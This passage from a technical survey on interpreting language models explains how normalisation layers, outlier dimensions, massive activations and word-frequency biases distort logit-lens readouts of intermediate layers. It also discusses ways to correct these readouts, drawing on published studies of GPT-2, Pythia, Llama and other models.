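Suppose the first coordinate of the toy model is large in the last layer on every text, so training gives it a gain of 0.1 to keep it from dominating the others. In the middle layer, however, this coordinate distinguishes "spider" from the other tokens. With a gain of (0.1, 1, 1), the logit of "spider" drops from 2 to 0.5 and its probability from 0.67 to 0.51. "Eight" also overtakes "legs" for second place, so the gain can change the order of the tokens as well as their probabilities.

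In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) applied the logit lens to GPT-2 Medium just before and just after the LayerNorm at the start of a layer, using 100 factual prompts. At layer 15, this LayerNorm lowered the probability of function words such as "the", "a" and "not" the most, and raised that of content words such as "Microsoft". The lens normalises both vectors again, so the difference must come from the layer's own gain and shift rather than its centring and division. Two LayerNorms in the same model can therefore lead to noticeably different word lists, though the experiment does not show which list describes the state better.

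### The same scores in every readout

The shift in LayerNorm has an effect that is easy to derive. Multiplying the unembedding into the formula gives

$$W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(h) = W_U\Big(\gamma \odot \frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}\Big) + W_U\beta.$$

The last term does not depend on $h$. It contains one fixed score per token, which the logit lens adds to every readout, at every layer and on every text. If one token's fixed score is 2 points higher than another's, this multiplies the odds of the first token over the second by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

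The constant $W_U\beta$ comes after the normalisation and is the same for all layers, unlike the missing vector $c_\ell$ from the previous section, which belongs inside the normalisation and differs for each layer. At the last layer, $W_U\beta$ is a legitimate part of the model's prediction, because training adjusted it together with the scores that last-layer states produce.

In an early layer, the state may point mostly in directions to which the unembedding gives little weight. The first term is then small, and the fixed scores can decide the ranking. In the toy model with the gain of (0.1, 1, 1), the logits for "spider", "legs" and "eight" were 0.5, −0.5 and 0. A shift of (0, 0.6, 0) adds 0, 0.6 and 0.6 to them, which puts "eight" first even though "spider" ranks first without the shift. Training may well make these scores favour common words, because they are the safest guesses when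 a state carries little information. Models whose RMSNorm has no shift lack these fixed scores, although they can acquire something similar in another way.

### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

RMSNorm divides each coordinate by the root mean square of all the coordinates, so a single extreme value can shrink the others. For the state (1, 0.5, 0), the root mean square is 0.65, and the first coordinate becomes about 1.55. For (1, 0.5, 100), the root mean square is 57.7, and the first coordinate becomes about 0.017. With the toy model's unembedding, the first state gives "legs" the highest logit, at 2.32, followed by "spider" at 1.55 and "eight" at 0.77. The second state gives 1.75 to "spider", 1.74 to "eight" and −1.71 to "legs". Nearly all of the second state's logits come from the entry of 100, and the other two entries together contribute less than 0.03 to any of them.

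In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each coordinate contributed to the cosine similarity between randomly chosen tokens in four language models with 768-entry states, including GPT-2 and XLNet. Between one and five "rogue dimensions" dominated the similarity in the later layers. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averaged 180 while the others averaged about −0.08. In GPT-2's last layer, similarities computed without the top three coordinates explained only 23 per cent of the variance in the full similarities.

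The same study found that these coordinates were not the most important for the models' predictions. But the test removed a coordinate by setting its gain and shift to zero, and these are applied after the division. The coordinate still counted towards the denominator, so the test could not detect its effect on the size of the others. The finding is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that outliers are harmless to a readout.

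Massive activations are more extreme, but they occur at only a few token positions. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines them roughly as entries that are above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median entry. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622, against a median of 0.2. That model's massive activations appeared in just two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In both LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, the team found no overlap between massive activations and the coordinates that are large across many tokens.

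A state in LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 entries, so a single entry of 2,622 brings the root mean square to at least 41. RMSNorm then shrinks a typical entry of 0.2 to less than 0.005.

Massive activations hardly depend on the text. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, its average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69 to 37 per cent. Replacing them with their averages over other texts did not change accuracy, so they work like a fixed bias that the model depends on. The proposed explanation is that they attract attention from other positions, which lets the model add a constant at those positions. In a readout from an RMSNorm model, a massive activation can therefore act as the shift that RMSNorm lacks. It contributes nearly the same scores on every text, while dividing by the root mean square makes everything specific to the text very small. Word lists at these positions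 should therefore be similar for every input.

The problem is worse in the middle of the network than at the end. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear at layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrink over the last layers. The final gain is therefore fitted to states in which these activations are already smaller. If the outlier in the toy state shrank from 100 to 10 by the last layer, the first coordinate would be 0.17 after normalisation, ten times its value in the middle layer.

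The number of affected positions depends on the model. In GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B, it is only the first token, which a researcher can easily leave out. In LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, massive activations also occur at punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of", so a strange readout at a comma in these models may provide little information about the sentence.

Outliers also affect readouts with learned corrections. In Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues found that moving a correction from a layer with the two outlier dimensions to a layer without them raised the loss more than moving one the other way. They also warn that the logit lens may make poor predictions partly because it depends on particular outliers being present or absent.

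### Dividing a logit among components

The state $h$ is a sum of contributions from attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) and other components. If the model's logits were $W_U h$, a researcher could calculate exactly how much each component added to a logit. The final normalisation prevents this because it divides the state by a quantity that depends on all the components together.

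The toy model's last state, (−1, 5, 1), is the sum of the middle state, (5, −1, 1), and the update, (−6, 6, 0). When the two are normalised separately, the middle state gives logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the update gives −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The sums are 0.78, 1 and 1.22, but the model's actual logits are 0, 1 and 2.

Normalising each part separately also hides how large it was. Katz and Belinkov applied the full logit lens to individual attention heads in GPT-2 Medium, which makes a tiny output look as decisive as a large one. When they ranked the heads by output length, only the few with the longest outputs shared many top words with the attention block's combined output. The length that the lens discards was therefore a good guide to which heads mattered. In a LayerNorm model, projecting ten components separately also adds the fixed scores $W_U\beta$ ten times instead of once.

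The usual solution is to freeze the scale by computing the denominator once from the complete last state and using it for every part. The root mean square of (−1, 5, 1) is 3. Dividing both parts by 3 gives logits of 2, 1 and 0 for the middle state and −2, 0 and 2 for the update, which add up correctly. This method is called direct logit attribution.

The frozen contributions always sum to the logits, but they do not show what would happen if a component were removed. Suppose one attention head contributed (0, 4, 0) to the last state. With the scale frozen at 3, the head appears to raise both "legs" and "eight" by 1.33, leaving the gap between them unchanged. Without the head, the state would be (−1, 1, 1), whose root mean square is 1, and the logits would be 0 for "spider", −1 for "legs" and 2 for "eight". The head therefore raised "legs" by 2 and did not change "eight".

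Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error in GPT-2 Small. They estimated each attention head's effect on the correct token's logit with the scale frozen, then compared the estimate with the true change when they subtracted the head's output from the last state. Across 1,000 text sequences, the average error was 49 per cent of the average true effect (95 per cent confidence interval: 30 to 66 per cent). Freezing the scale is even worse for entropy neurons, because it removes the main way they affect the output.

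The error can be much smaller in other settings. *Surrogate Fidelity* deleted parts of a prompt and split the resulting change in the last state into a direct effect, computed with the old denominator, and an indirect effect from the change in the denominator. The indirect effects were small. One likely reason is that this study measured the difference between the logits of two answer tokens, while Baroni and colleagues measured a single logit. A change of scale multiplies every logit by the same factor, so much of its effect can cancel when one logit is subtracted from another.

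Freezing also changes layer-by-layer readouts. The logit lens divides the layer-5 state by its own size, while a running total of frozen contributions divides it by the size of the last state. In GPT-2, states grow severalfold with depth, so the frozen version gives much smaller logits and a much flatter distribution in early layers. Both versions rank the tokens the same way with RMSNorm, but the rankings may differ with LayerNorm because the fixed scores keep their full size while everything else shrinks.

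### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Another option is to remove the division from the model, as Baroni and colleagues did for all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed number, its average over many tokens, which makes the LayerNorm a linear map plus a constant. Replacing every LayerNorm at once ruined the model, so they replaced them one at a time and continued training in between.

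The resulting models predict text nearly as well as the originals. On a filtered set of test texts, the largest model's loss rose by only 0.03. On the unfiltered set, its average loss was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, although the median was close to normal. The difference came from a few sequences on which the model was wildly overconfident.

Removing LayerNorm reduced the error of direct logit attribution from 49 per cent to exactly zero. The error must be zero because, with a fixed denominator, the frozen estimate and the true effect are the same calculation. Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate. This method uses gradients to quickly estimate the effect of copying part of a state from one prompt into another. Researchers had blamed LayerNorm for its errors, but other nonlinear parts of the network are probably responsible.

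Removing LayerNorm also confirmed the role of the entropy neurons. In the new version of GPT-2 Medium, fixing the three main entropy neurons at their average values no longer affected the loss. The model had also become overconfident, with the average entropy of its output down from 2.86 to 2.53. The first token's state no longer stood out for its length, which jumps to about 3,600 early in the original network but stays between about 300 and 500 without LayerNorm.

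These models let researchers split a logit exactly, but they do not solve the logit lens's other problems. A missing constant and drifting directions can distort a readout even when the final step is linear. They are also new models, and Baroni and colleagues caution against treating their internals as identical to those of the originals. The method has so far worked only on GPT-2, where the larger sizes already needed a lot of adjustment.

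### Which formula did a study use?

Published descriptions of the logit lens differ in how they normalise the intermediate state. Katz and Belinkov apply the full final LayerNorm, which Barez and colleagues leave out. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026), a study of why models miscount letters, applies the "corresponding" normalisation to each state, which could mean the final normalisation or that layer's own. A written formula may also be shorthand for code that does something else.

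In the toy model, each choice gives a different readout of the same state, (5, −1, 1). As before, the gain is (0.1, 1, 1) and the shift is (0, 0.6, 0).

| Steps before the unembedding | "spider" | "legs" | "eight" | Probability of "spider" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Division | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Division and gain | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Division, gain and shift | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

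In an RMSNorm model, leaving out only the division by the root mean square does not change the ranking of tokens, so ranks are still comparable between two studies that differ only in this step. Leaving out the gain or the shift can change the ranking. Leaving out LayerNorm's centring can also change it, unless the software has already centred the model's weights. Probabilities, entropies and KL divergences are not comparable between any of these versions.

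Omitting the division also affects trends across layers, because the logits then grow with the length of the state. In the largest GPT-2, if a state kept the same direction from layer 5 to layer 41, its logits would be nearly five times larger by layer 41. The entropy of the token distribution would fall steadily, even though the ranking of the tokens never changed. Datta and colleagues track the gap in probability between the model's answer and the correct one from layer to layer, and the size of that gap depends on which normalisation they applied.

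Normalising twice also causes errors, and is the suspected fault in Billa's last-layer result for Qwen. The second division undoes any overall change of scale, but the gain multiplies the state twice, so coordinates with a small gain nearly disappear. A simple check for this mistake is to apply the lens to the last state and confirm that it reproduces the model's output exactly.

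## Why do frequent and memorised words crowd the readout?

A language model that ignored the text so far could still beat chance by always guessing "the". Good predictions therefore combine a standing preference for common words with evidence from the context. For a token $v$ and a context $x$, Bayes' rule separates the two:

$$\log p(v \mid x) = \log p(v) + \log \frac{p(x \mid v)}{p(x)}.$$

The term $\log p(v)$ depends only on how common the token is. The other term measures how much more likely this context is before $v$ than before tokens in general. Logits equal log probabilities up to a constant that all tokens share, so a token's logit is in effect the sum of these two terms. A model need not compute them separately, but its output has to reflect both.

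Suppose the text is about Mars, and the preference is 4 for "the" and 0 for "Mars", which makes "the" about 55 times as common.

| Token | Preference | Early evidence | Early score | Late evidence | Late score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 4 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 2 | 6 |
| Mars | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 9 | 9 |

In the early layer, the evidence for "Mars" is already stronger than the evidence for "the" (1.0 against 0.2), yet "the" gets 96 per cent of their combined probability. By the late layer, "Mars" gets 95 per cent. Someone who saw only the early list would wrongly conclude that the model had not begun to identify the planet.

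Common words can also top the list when the evidence for another word is strong but poorly aligned with the unembedding. Suppose the early layer holds evidence of strength 9 for "Mars", but its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with the unembedding row for "Mars". The readout then registers only 0.9, and "the" still comes first. The resulting list is almost the same as when the evidence is weak.

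All of this assumes that a readout from an early layer includes the preference for common words, which depends on where the model stores it. If the preference is in the shift of the final normalisation, it affects every readout. If it is in a vector that later layers add to the state, the readouts of earlier layers don't include it, and common words may rank lower there than in the model's output.

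### The shift in GPT-2 and BERT

In small models, the fixed scores $W_U\beta$ from the shift closely follow word frequency. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) removed the shift from four sizes of GPT-2 and two sizes of BERT, which fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one. They measured the KL divergence between each model's average prediction over 5,000 texts and the word frequencies in the training data.

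In GPT-2 Small, removing the shift raised the divergence from 0.14 to 0.83. Common words lost probability, rare words gained it, and the average prediction became flatter. The effect shrank quickly as model size increased. All four GPT-2 models started at 0.14, but the divergence rose to only 0.34 in the medium model and 0.17 in the two largest. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, followed the same pattern. Removing the shift raised perplexity from 19.4 to 65.9 in GPT-2 Small but only from 11.4 to 12.1 in the largest model.

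A logit-lens readout of GPT-2 Small therefore starts with a strong preference for common words at every layer. The largest GPT-2, on which nostalgebraist demonstrated the lens, must get most of its preference from somewhere else. Architecture alone is a poor guide to the source. In BERT's base model, removing the LayerNorm shift raised the divergence from 0.20 to 0.39. Removing BERT's extra bias raised it only to 0.23, even though that bias has one entry per vocabulary token and would be the obvious place to record word frequencies.

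The shift can also change when a model is trained on new text. Kobayashi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small further on abstracts of machine-learning papers and correlated the shift's score for each token with the token's frequency. The rank correlation with frequencies in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62, while the correlation with frequencies in the original training data fell from 0.78 to 0.73. Words from the new field can therefore move up the readout at every layer and on every prompt, even unrelated ones. A researcher who compares readouts before and after such training could mistake this for new content in the early layers.

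### How the unembedding encodes frequency

A model can prefer common words without any shift. A token's average logit is the dot product of its row in the unembedding, $w_v$, with the average normalised last state, $\bar h$. If that average state points in a fairly constant direction, rows that point the same way get a head start on every text. Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, derive the relation

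$$\log \bar p(v) \approx w_v \cdot \bar h - B,$$

where $\bar p(v)$ is the token's average probability and $B$ is nearly the same for all tokens. The derivation replaces the log of an average with the average of the logs, which is accurate only if a token's logit does not vary too much between texts.

To check the relation, they used a linear regression to predict average probabilities from 8,192 Wikipedia passages, with the unembedding rows as input. The fit explained between 86 and 89 per cent of the variance in the log probabilities for GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B and GPT-J, another open model. When random numbers replaced the probabilities, it explained essentially none of the variance. Because the regression could choose any direction, a good fit shows only that the rows encode frequency, not that the average state uses it.

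Cho and colleagues filled this gap by moving single rows along the fitted direction to make a token up to 20 times more or less likely. This has the predicted effect only if the model's last states point in that direction on average. In GPT-2 Small, the token's probability was typically within a factor of 1.2 of the target, compared with a factor of 3 without the edit. The factor was about 1.4 in GPT-J and about 1.9 in GPT-2 XL, so the relation is less exact in the largest GPT-2.

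The logit lens multiplies the same rows by the states of earlier layers, whose average may point elsewhere. In general, a token's standing preference at layer $\ell$ is

$$s_\ell(v) = w_v \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big].$$

$s_\ell$ may not favour common words before the last layer. If the average state at layer 10 points towards the rows of some rare word fragments, those fragments will crowd the list on every prompt instead.

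In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) looked for such shared directions in the weights of newer models using singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which the rows of a matrix vary most. In GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the tokens at the top of the leading direction were punctuation and words such as "and", "the" and "to". In Gemma-2-2B, they were English words in pre-nineteenth-century spellings. These results may be more alike than they look, because the sign of a singular direction is arbitrary and Miyashita's code lists the tokens at only one end. Gemma's archaic spellings could be the rare end of a direction that has common words at the other. The preprint, by a single author at a company, does not test this possibility.

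### Models without a shift

RMSNorm models such as Llama 3 have no shift, so something else in the last state must favour common words. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) traced much of the effect to a few coordinates. They ran eight models on 50,000 100-word passages from Wikipedia and looked for last-layer coordinates that were extreme on at least half of them. Each model had 4 to 38 of these outlier dimensions, out of several thousand coordinates. Unlike massive activations, outlier dimensions are large on most inputs.

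The team then set the outlier dimensions to zero and counted how often the model still predicted the next token correctly and how many different tokens it predicted across all passages.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, intact (%) | Accuracy, zeroed (%) | Distinct predictions, intact | Distinct predictions, zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 7,504 | 11,116 |
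| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 7,911 | 9,026 |

Setting random coordinates to zero, in the same number as the outlier dimensions, never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. With everything except the outlier dimensions set to zero, Llama-3-8B predicted just 150 different tokens, most often "in" (15,172 times) and a comma (10,063 times). In Pythia-12B, the 36 outlier dimensions contributed about as much to the logits of the common words they favour as the other 5,084 coordinates together. When the context calls for a rarer word, those other coordinates have to outweigh the outlier dimensions.

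Mistral-7B and OLMo2-13B behaved like the first three models in the table. Gemma and OPT barely depended on their outlier dimensions, and StableLM-12B showed the opposite effect, predicting fewer distinct tokens after the change. So outlier dimensions lead many models, but not all, to favour frequent words.

Most coordinates that are outliers in the last layer are not outliers in earlier layers. A logit lens at a middle layer of Llama 3 therefore probably misses much of the boost that common words receive at the end, and the standing preference for these words lies largely in the missing constant $c_\ell$. The same can happen in models that have a shift. Pythia uses LayerNorm, yet outlier dimensions still produce much of its boost to common words.

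### Neurons that adjust for frequency

Some neurons in the last feed-forward network change the preference for frequent tokens from one position to the next. Besides the entropy neurons described in the previous section, Stolfo and colleagues identified token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to its log frequency. They studied these neurons mainly in Pythia 410M, because its public training data let them count the tokens exactly.

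Their test isolates one direction in the space of logits, with entries

$$v_{\text{freq}}(i) = \log p_{\text{freq}}(i) - \text{mean}\big(\log p_{\text{freq}}\big),$$

where $p_{\text{freq}}(i)$ is the share of token $i$ in the training data. As with entropy neurons, they measured how much fixing a neuron at its average changed the loss, but this time they repeated the measurement with the logits held constant along this direction. For most neurons this made little difference. For a few, a substantial part of the effect disappeared, so those neurons work largely by moving the output towards or away from the overall word frequencies. GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B have such neurons too.

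A neuron in the last layer of Pythia 410M moves the output closer to overall word frequencies by making common words less likely and rare ones more likely. Without it, the model would predict common words more often than their frequency justifies. A readout taken just before the last layer misses this correction, so it may show too many common words, even if earlier readouts show too few. This complicates the view that later layers simply replace common words with specific ones.

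Stolfo and colleagues also found that when Pythia 410M is uncertain, its final output moves towards the overall word frequencies, so the model falls back on common words when the context gives little guidance. This finding does not establish whether the same happens in the early layers, before most of the computation has taken place.

### Are common words the model's first guesses?

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) argue that early layers predict frequent tokens because they have little contextual information, and that later layers replace most of these predictions with words that fit the context. They call this process "guess-then-refine".

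Researchers cut Wikipedia passages at random points and had GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B predict the next token. At every layer they recorded the top token of a tuned lens, a readout trained to match the model's final output. They also sorted each model's vocabulary by how often each token appears in Wikipedia. The ten most common tokens made up about a quarter of the text, and those outside the top thousand made up 35 to 40 per cent.

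After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the lens's top token was one of the ten most common tokens in more than 75 per cent of cases, compared with about a third for the model's final predictions. Around 80 per cent of these early top tokens differed from the final prediction. When the first layer's top token came from outside the thousand most common, it almost never matched the final prediction. The other three models showed a similar pattern.

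The rival explanation is that the lens supplies these words. Suppose a layer held nothing useful about the next token. A lens trained on that layer could do no better than ignore the state and give the same distribution $q$ every time. If $p_x$ is the model's output on text $x$ and $\bar p$ is the average of these outputs, the training loss splits into

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}(p_x \,\|\, q)\big] = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}(p_x \,\|\, \bar p)\big] + D_{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, q).$$

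Only the last term depends on $q$, and it is smallest when $q = \bar p$. The best constant answer is therefore the model's average output, in which a very common token such as "the" ranks highest. The lens would give this answer even for a layer filled with random numbers, so a readout with "the" at the top is not by itself evidence that the layer encodes a prediction of "the".

A layer with no information about the next token would always put the same common token on top, so the ten most common tokens would make up 100 per cent of the top predictions. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B they make up just over 75 per cent, which means that this layer already carries some information about the next token. The predictions within that 75 per cent could still be mostly the lens's default.

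In one of several controls, Gupta and colleagues compared each token's average probability under the tuned lens with its average in the final output, and found that the lens did not give common words any extra probability. But the lens's training rewards matching those final averages, and even a lens that ignored the state altogether would pass this test perfectly.

They also trained a lens in which the token "the" counted for only a thousandth of its normal weight in the loss, but "the" was still the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers of Pythia-6.9B. This result doesn't show whether "the" comes from the state or from a default the lens learned, whichever way the weighting was applied. If it applied to the token's own term in the KL sum, even a perfect lens should have learned to give "the" about a thousandth of its usual share, so the result would suggest that the training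 had not fully taken effect. If it applied to the positions where "the" was the right answer, the lens could still have learned its default from all the other positions, where the model's outputs contained "the" as a plausible alternative.

Common words dominate only in the early layers, but this does not rule out an artefact of training. A further argument is that such an artefact should appear at every layer, because the team trained each layer's lens with the same loss. However, a default matters only where the lens has little else to go on, so it too would fade as later layers supply more evidence.

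The comparison with the logit lens, which has no training of its own, is the most telling result. In the early layers, its top tokens were mostly outside the thousand most common, and in Pythia-6.9B it gave frequent words far less probability than the final output did. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's known failure in early layers. Rare tokens then dominate the top ranks because there are tens of thousands of them. This explanation is probably right, and it fits the evidence that these models add much of their preference for common words late. But the two readouts still give completely different first guesses from the same states, and only the lens trained to imitate the output shows common words.

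The guess-then-refine account is partly right. Someone predicting the next token from only an affine map of the early states would mostly have to guess common words, which shows how little the early layers reveal about that token. The stronger claim, that the model itself proposes these words and then revises them, would need evidence that later layers use the proposal.

The team ran one experiment that does not depend on a lens. They copied states from a sentiment question, with the answers "positive" and "negative", into Pythia-6.9B while it processed a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with one of the letters A to D when they copied early states, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied late ones. This supports the separate claim that the model determines the set of possible answers before it selects one, but it does not test whether frequent words in early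 layers are guesses.

The lens's default also affects a second result from the same work. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, when the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first reached the top of the list around layer 5, on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives got there closer to layer 20. Gupta and colleagues conclude that easier words need less computation. But a lens that puts "the" on top by default will already rank it first in early layers whenever "the" is the final prediction. Determiners may well be easier, but this comparison does not correct for the lens's default.

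### Word pairs and memorised phrases

A preference for frequent words doesn't depend on the context. Word pairs are the next simplest case, because they depend only on the current token. For example, "York" often follows "New", so a readout could list "York" after "New" even if the model had processed nothing else in the sentence.

The residual stream provides a direct path for such pairs, because every state is the embedding of the current token, $e_u$, plus the layers' updates. Leaving aside the normalisation, the logit lens gives a candidate $v$ the score

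$$w_v \cdot e_u + w_v \cdot (\text{updates}).$$

The term $w_v \cdot e_u$ depends only on the pair $(u, v)$, so it is in effect a table with one score for every pair of tokens. A model with no layers would have only this table, and its predictions would be best if the table recorded how often each token follows each other token. In a deeper model, the term stays in every readout until later layers cancel or outweigh it.

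Tied embeddings prevent the table from storing word order. In GPT-2, the row $w_v$ and the embedding $e_v$ are the same vector, so the score of "York" after "New" equals the score of "New" after "York". The final normalisation changes this only slightly, because its gain scales both dot products in the same way. If GPT-2's early readouts contain ordered pairs, the first layers must have added them. An untied model can store such pairs in the direct path.

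To complete a longer phrase, a model needs more than the current token. In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) tested models on 814 English idioms, such as "make a mountain out of a molehill", whose last word can be predicted only from the whole phrase. They counted an idiom as memorised if the model completed it correctly, which GPT-2 Medium did for 364 of them. They then read each layer through the embedding matrix and tracked the rank of the model's final prediction. For comparison, they did the same for idioms that the model got wrong and for short sequences from Wikipedia.

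Memorised endings did not crowd the early readouts, where they ranked lower than other predictions. Their average starting rank was about 6,000 in GPT-2 Medium, compared with about 3,000 for other predictions, and about 3,000 in GPT-2 Large, compared with about 1,500. The memorised words then climbed close to the top rank while their probability stayed near zero. Their probability rose steeply only in the upper layers, to more than 0.6. Other predictions ended at about 0.2, and their climb in rank was much less distinct from their rise in probability.

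Haviv and colleagues suggest that ordinary predictions start higher because early layers detect shallow patterns such as common word pairs, whereas an idiom requires the whole phrase. They dismissed word frequency as an alternative explanation because it correlated only weakly with rank at the first layer (−0.22 in GPT-2 Medium and −0.18 in GPT-2 Large). This test is weak because they used the Pearson correlation, which measures a straight-line relation, and word frequencies are so uneven that a few very common words dominate the result. Even if rank closely followed the logarithm of frequency, its Pearson correlation with frequency itself could be low.

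Word pairs are a plausible but untested explanation. The team removed idioms from the dataset if several models could predict the ending from a piece of up to four words. This was sensible for studying memory, but it also removed most phrases in which a word pair could have supplied the ending. The team also didn't measure how much of any readout came from the embedding of the last word alone.

Some support comes from how Pythia-6.9B recalls facts with multi-token answers. In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, the first token of a three-token answer became the tuned lens's top prediction at about layer 27 on average, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. In an answer like "New York City", the last word is easy to predict from the words just before it, so it can appear early in the readout. Memorised word pairs would produce this pattern, but so would any mechanism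 that uses the earlier part of the answer.

Interventions give better evidence than readouts of where the model retrieves a memorised phrase. Haviv and colleagues tested GPT-2 Medium on 100 idioms it had memorised while switching off parts of its feed-forward networks, up to three layers at a time. Switching off all but the ten most active neurons in the first layer changed every prediction. The effect fell sharply over roughly the first ten layers, and interventions in the upper layers rarely changed the predicted word. This agrees with the readouts, in which the upper layers mainly raise the probability of a word that is already ranked first. The first-layer result probably has little to do with memory, though, because deleting Pythia's first layer also seriously harmed its performance on ordinary text.

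The same two stages appeared for 786 facts that GPT-2 Medium completed correctly, except that the probability of the answer fell from 0.62 to 0.21 over the last two layers. The team found that most of these prompts had more than one correct continuation, which would explain a low final probability, but not why the probability in the readout was so much higher two layers earlier. If the last layers adjust confidence, as entropy neurons do, they would produce such a drop, and a readout taken just before them would overstate the model's certainty.

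The evidence on memorised text is thin. The idiom study covers two model families from 2018 and 2019, with fewer than a billion parameters, and tests only single final words, not the long passages that larger models can repeat verbatim. Its formula for the readout also leaves out the final normalisation. If the code did the same, the readout lacked the scores that the normalisation's shift gives common words, and the early ranks would differ from those of a standard logit lens. The direct path guarantees that the current token affects every readout, but it is unknown how many words in a typical list come from memorised pairs or phrases.

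### Correcting for frequency

A readout used to forecast the model's output needs to keep the preference for frequent and memorised words, because the model's own prediction includes it. When the readout is instead meant to show what a layer has computed from the context, the preference is unnecessary and can be removed in three simple ways.

The easiest correction is to subtract the constant scores $W_U\beta$ from the logits. In the example at the start of this section, if the whole preference came from the shift, "the" would fall from 4.2 to 0.2 in the early layer and "Mars" would lead with 1.0. The correction needs no data and is the same at every layer. It resembles logit adjustment, a standard technique for training classifiers when some classes are much rarer than others. Kobayashi and colleagues point out this parallel and note that weakening the shift during text generation makes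 the output more varied.

Subtracting the shift helps most in small GPT-2 models, but it can also overcorrect there. The rest of the network was trained with the shift in place, and without it GPT-2 Small predicts rare words too often. Weakening the shift too much made the generated text repetitive and ungrammatical, with more proper nouns. In the largest GPT-2, the subtraction leaves most of the preference for frequent words in place, and in an RMSNorm model there is nothing to subtract.

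Subtracting the average readout is a more general correction. At each layer, a researcher runs the lens on many unrelated texts, averages the logits of each token and subtracts this average from the readout being studied. The average is the standing preference $s_\ell(v)$, so the correction removes it whether it comes from the shift, an outlier dimension or any other constant part of the state. The correction can raise logits as well as lower them. In the early layers of Pythia-6.9B, where the logit lens gives common words too little probability, it would tend to raise them.

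The choice of texts matters, because the correction removes whatever they have in common. If all the texts are about astronomy, "Mars" will have a high average, and subtracting it will hide the word the researcher is looking for. The correction also does not address drift.

Noise can also keep the right word from reaching the top of the list after the common words are removed. Suppose the average early scores are 4.1 for "the" and 0.1 for "Mars". Subtracting these averages leaves 0.1 and 0.9, so "Mars" is now well ahead of "the". But the readout contains about 50,000 other tokens, whose corrected scores vary randomly around zero. If those scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3, about 70 unrelated tokens will score above 0.9 by chance, and "Mars" will rank around 70th.

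Comparing a word with others of similar frequency avoids much of this problem. The researcher picks, say, 99 unrelated words about as common as "Mars" and checks how "Mars" ranks among them, rather than in the whole vocabulary. With the same numbers, its uncorrected score of 1.0 is three standard deviations above their average of 0.1, so it would usually rank first. This is good evidence that the readout responds to something about Mars and not just to how common the word is. The method works with any lens and doesn't change the logits.

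The main drawback of frequency matching is that the researcher must choose the concept in advance, so it can confirm a suspicion but cannot reveal an unexpected word. Good frequency counts can be hard to get because developers often keep their training data private. Macocco and colleagues had to estimate frequencies from Wikipedia text for most of their models. The counts must be for tokens rather than words, since "Mars" with and without a leading space are usually different tokens with different frequencies. Even when two tokens are equally common, the average state at a middle layer may give one a higher score for reasons unrelated to frequency. Subtracting each token's average score before ranking the matched words removes that difference.

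## What can a ranked list of single tokens not show?

Even if every layer used the final layer's coordinates, the model stored every concept as a direction, and no word had a built-in advantage, a readout would still return a list of separate tokens. The list has no entry for a concept without a single-token name, and it does not show how its entries relate to each other. It also misses information in directions that barely affect the unembedding's output. Because it describes a single layer, it cannot show which entries later layers will remove.

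### Concepts longer than one token

A "prompt injection" is an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads. Gurnee and colleagues note in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a readout shows this concept as two entries, "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to put together. Word fragments are harder to recognise. On a transcript about blackmail, the Jacobian lens listed "black" and "ext", the second probably from "extortion". Some abstract concepts may have no closely matching token and be spread thinly over many.

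The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, determines which concepts a single token can name. "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B, according to *PatchLens*. Two models could therefore represent the building equally well even if only one has a single token for its name.

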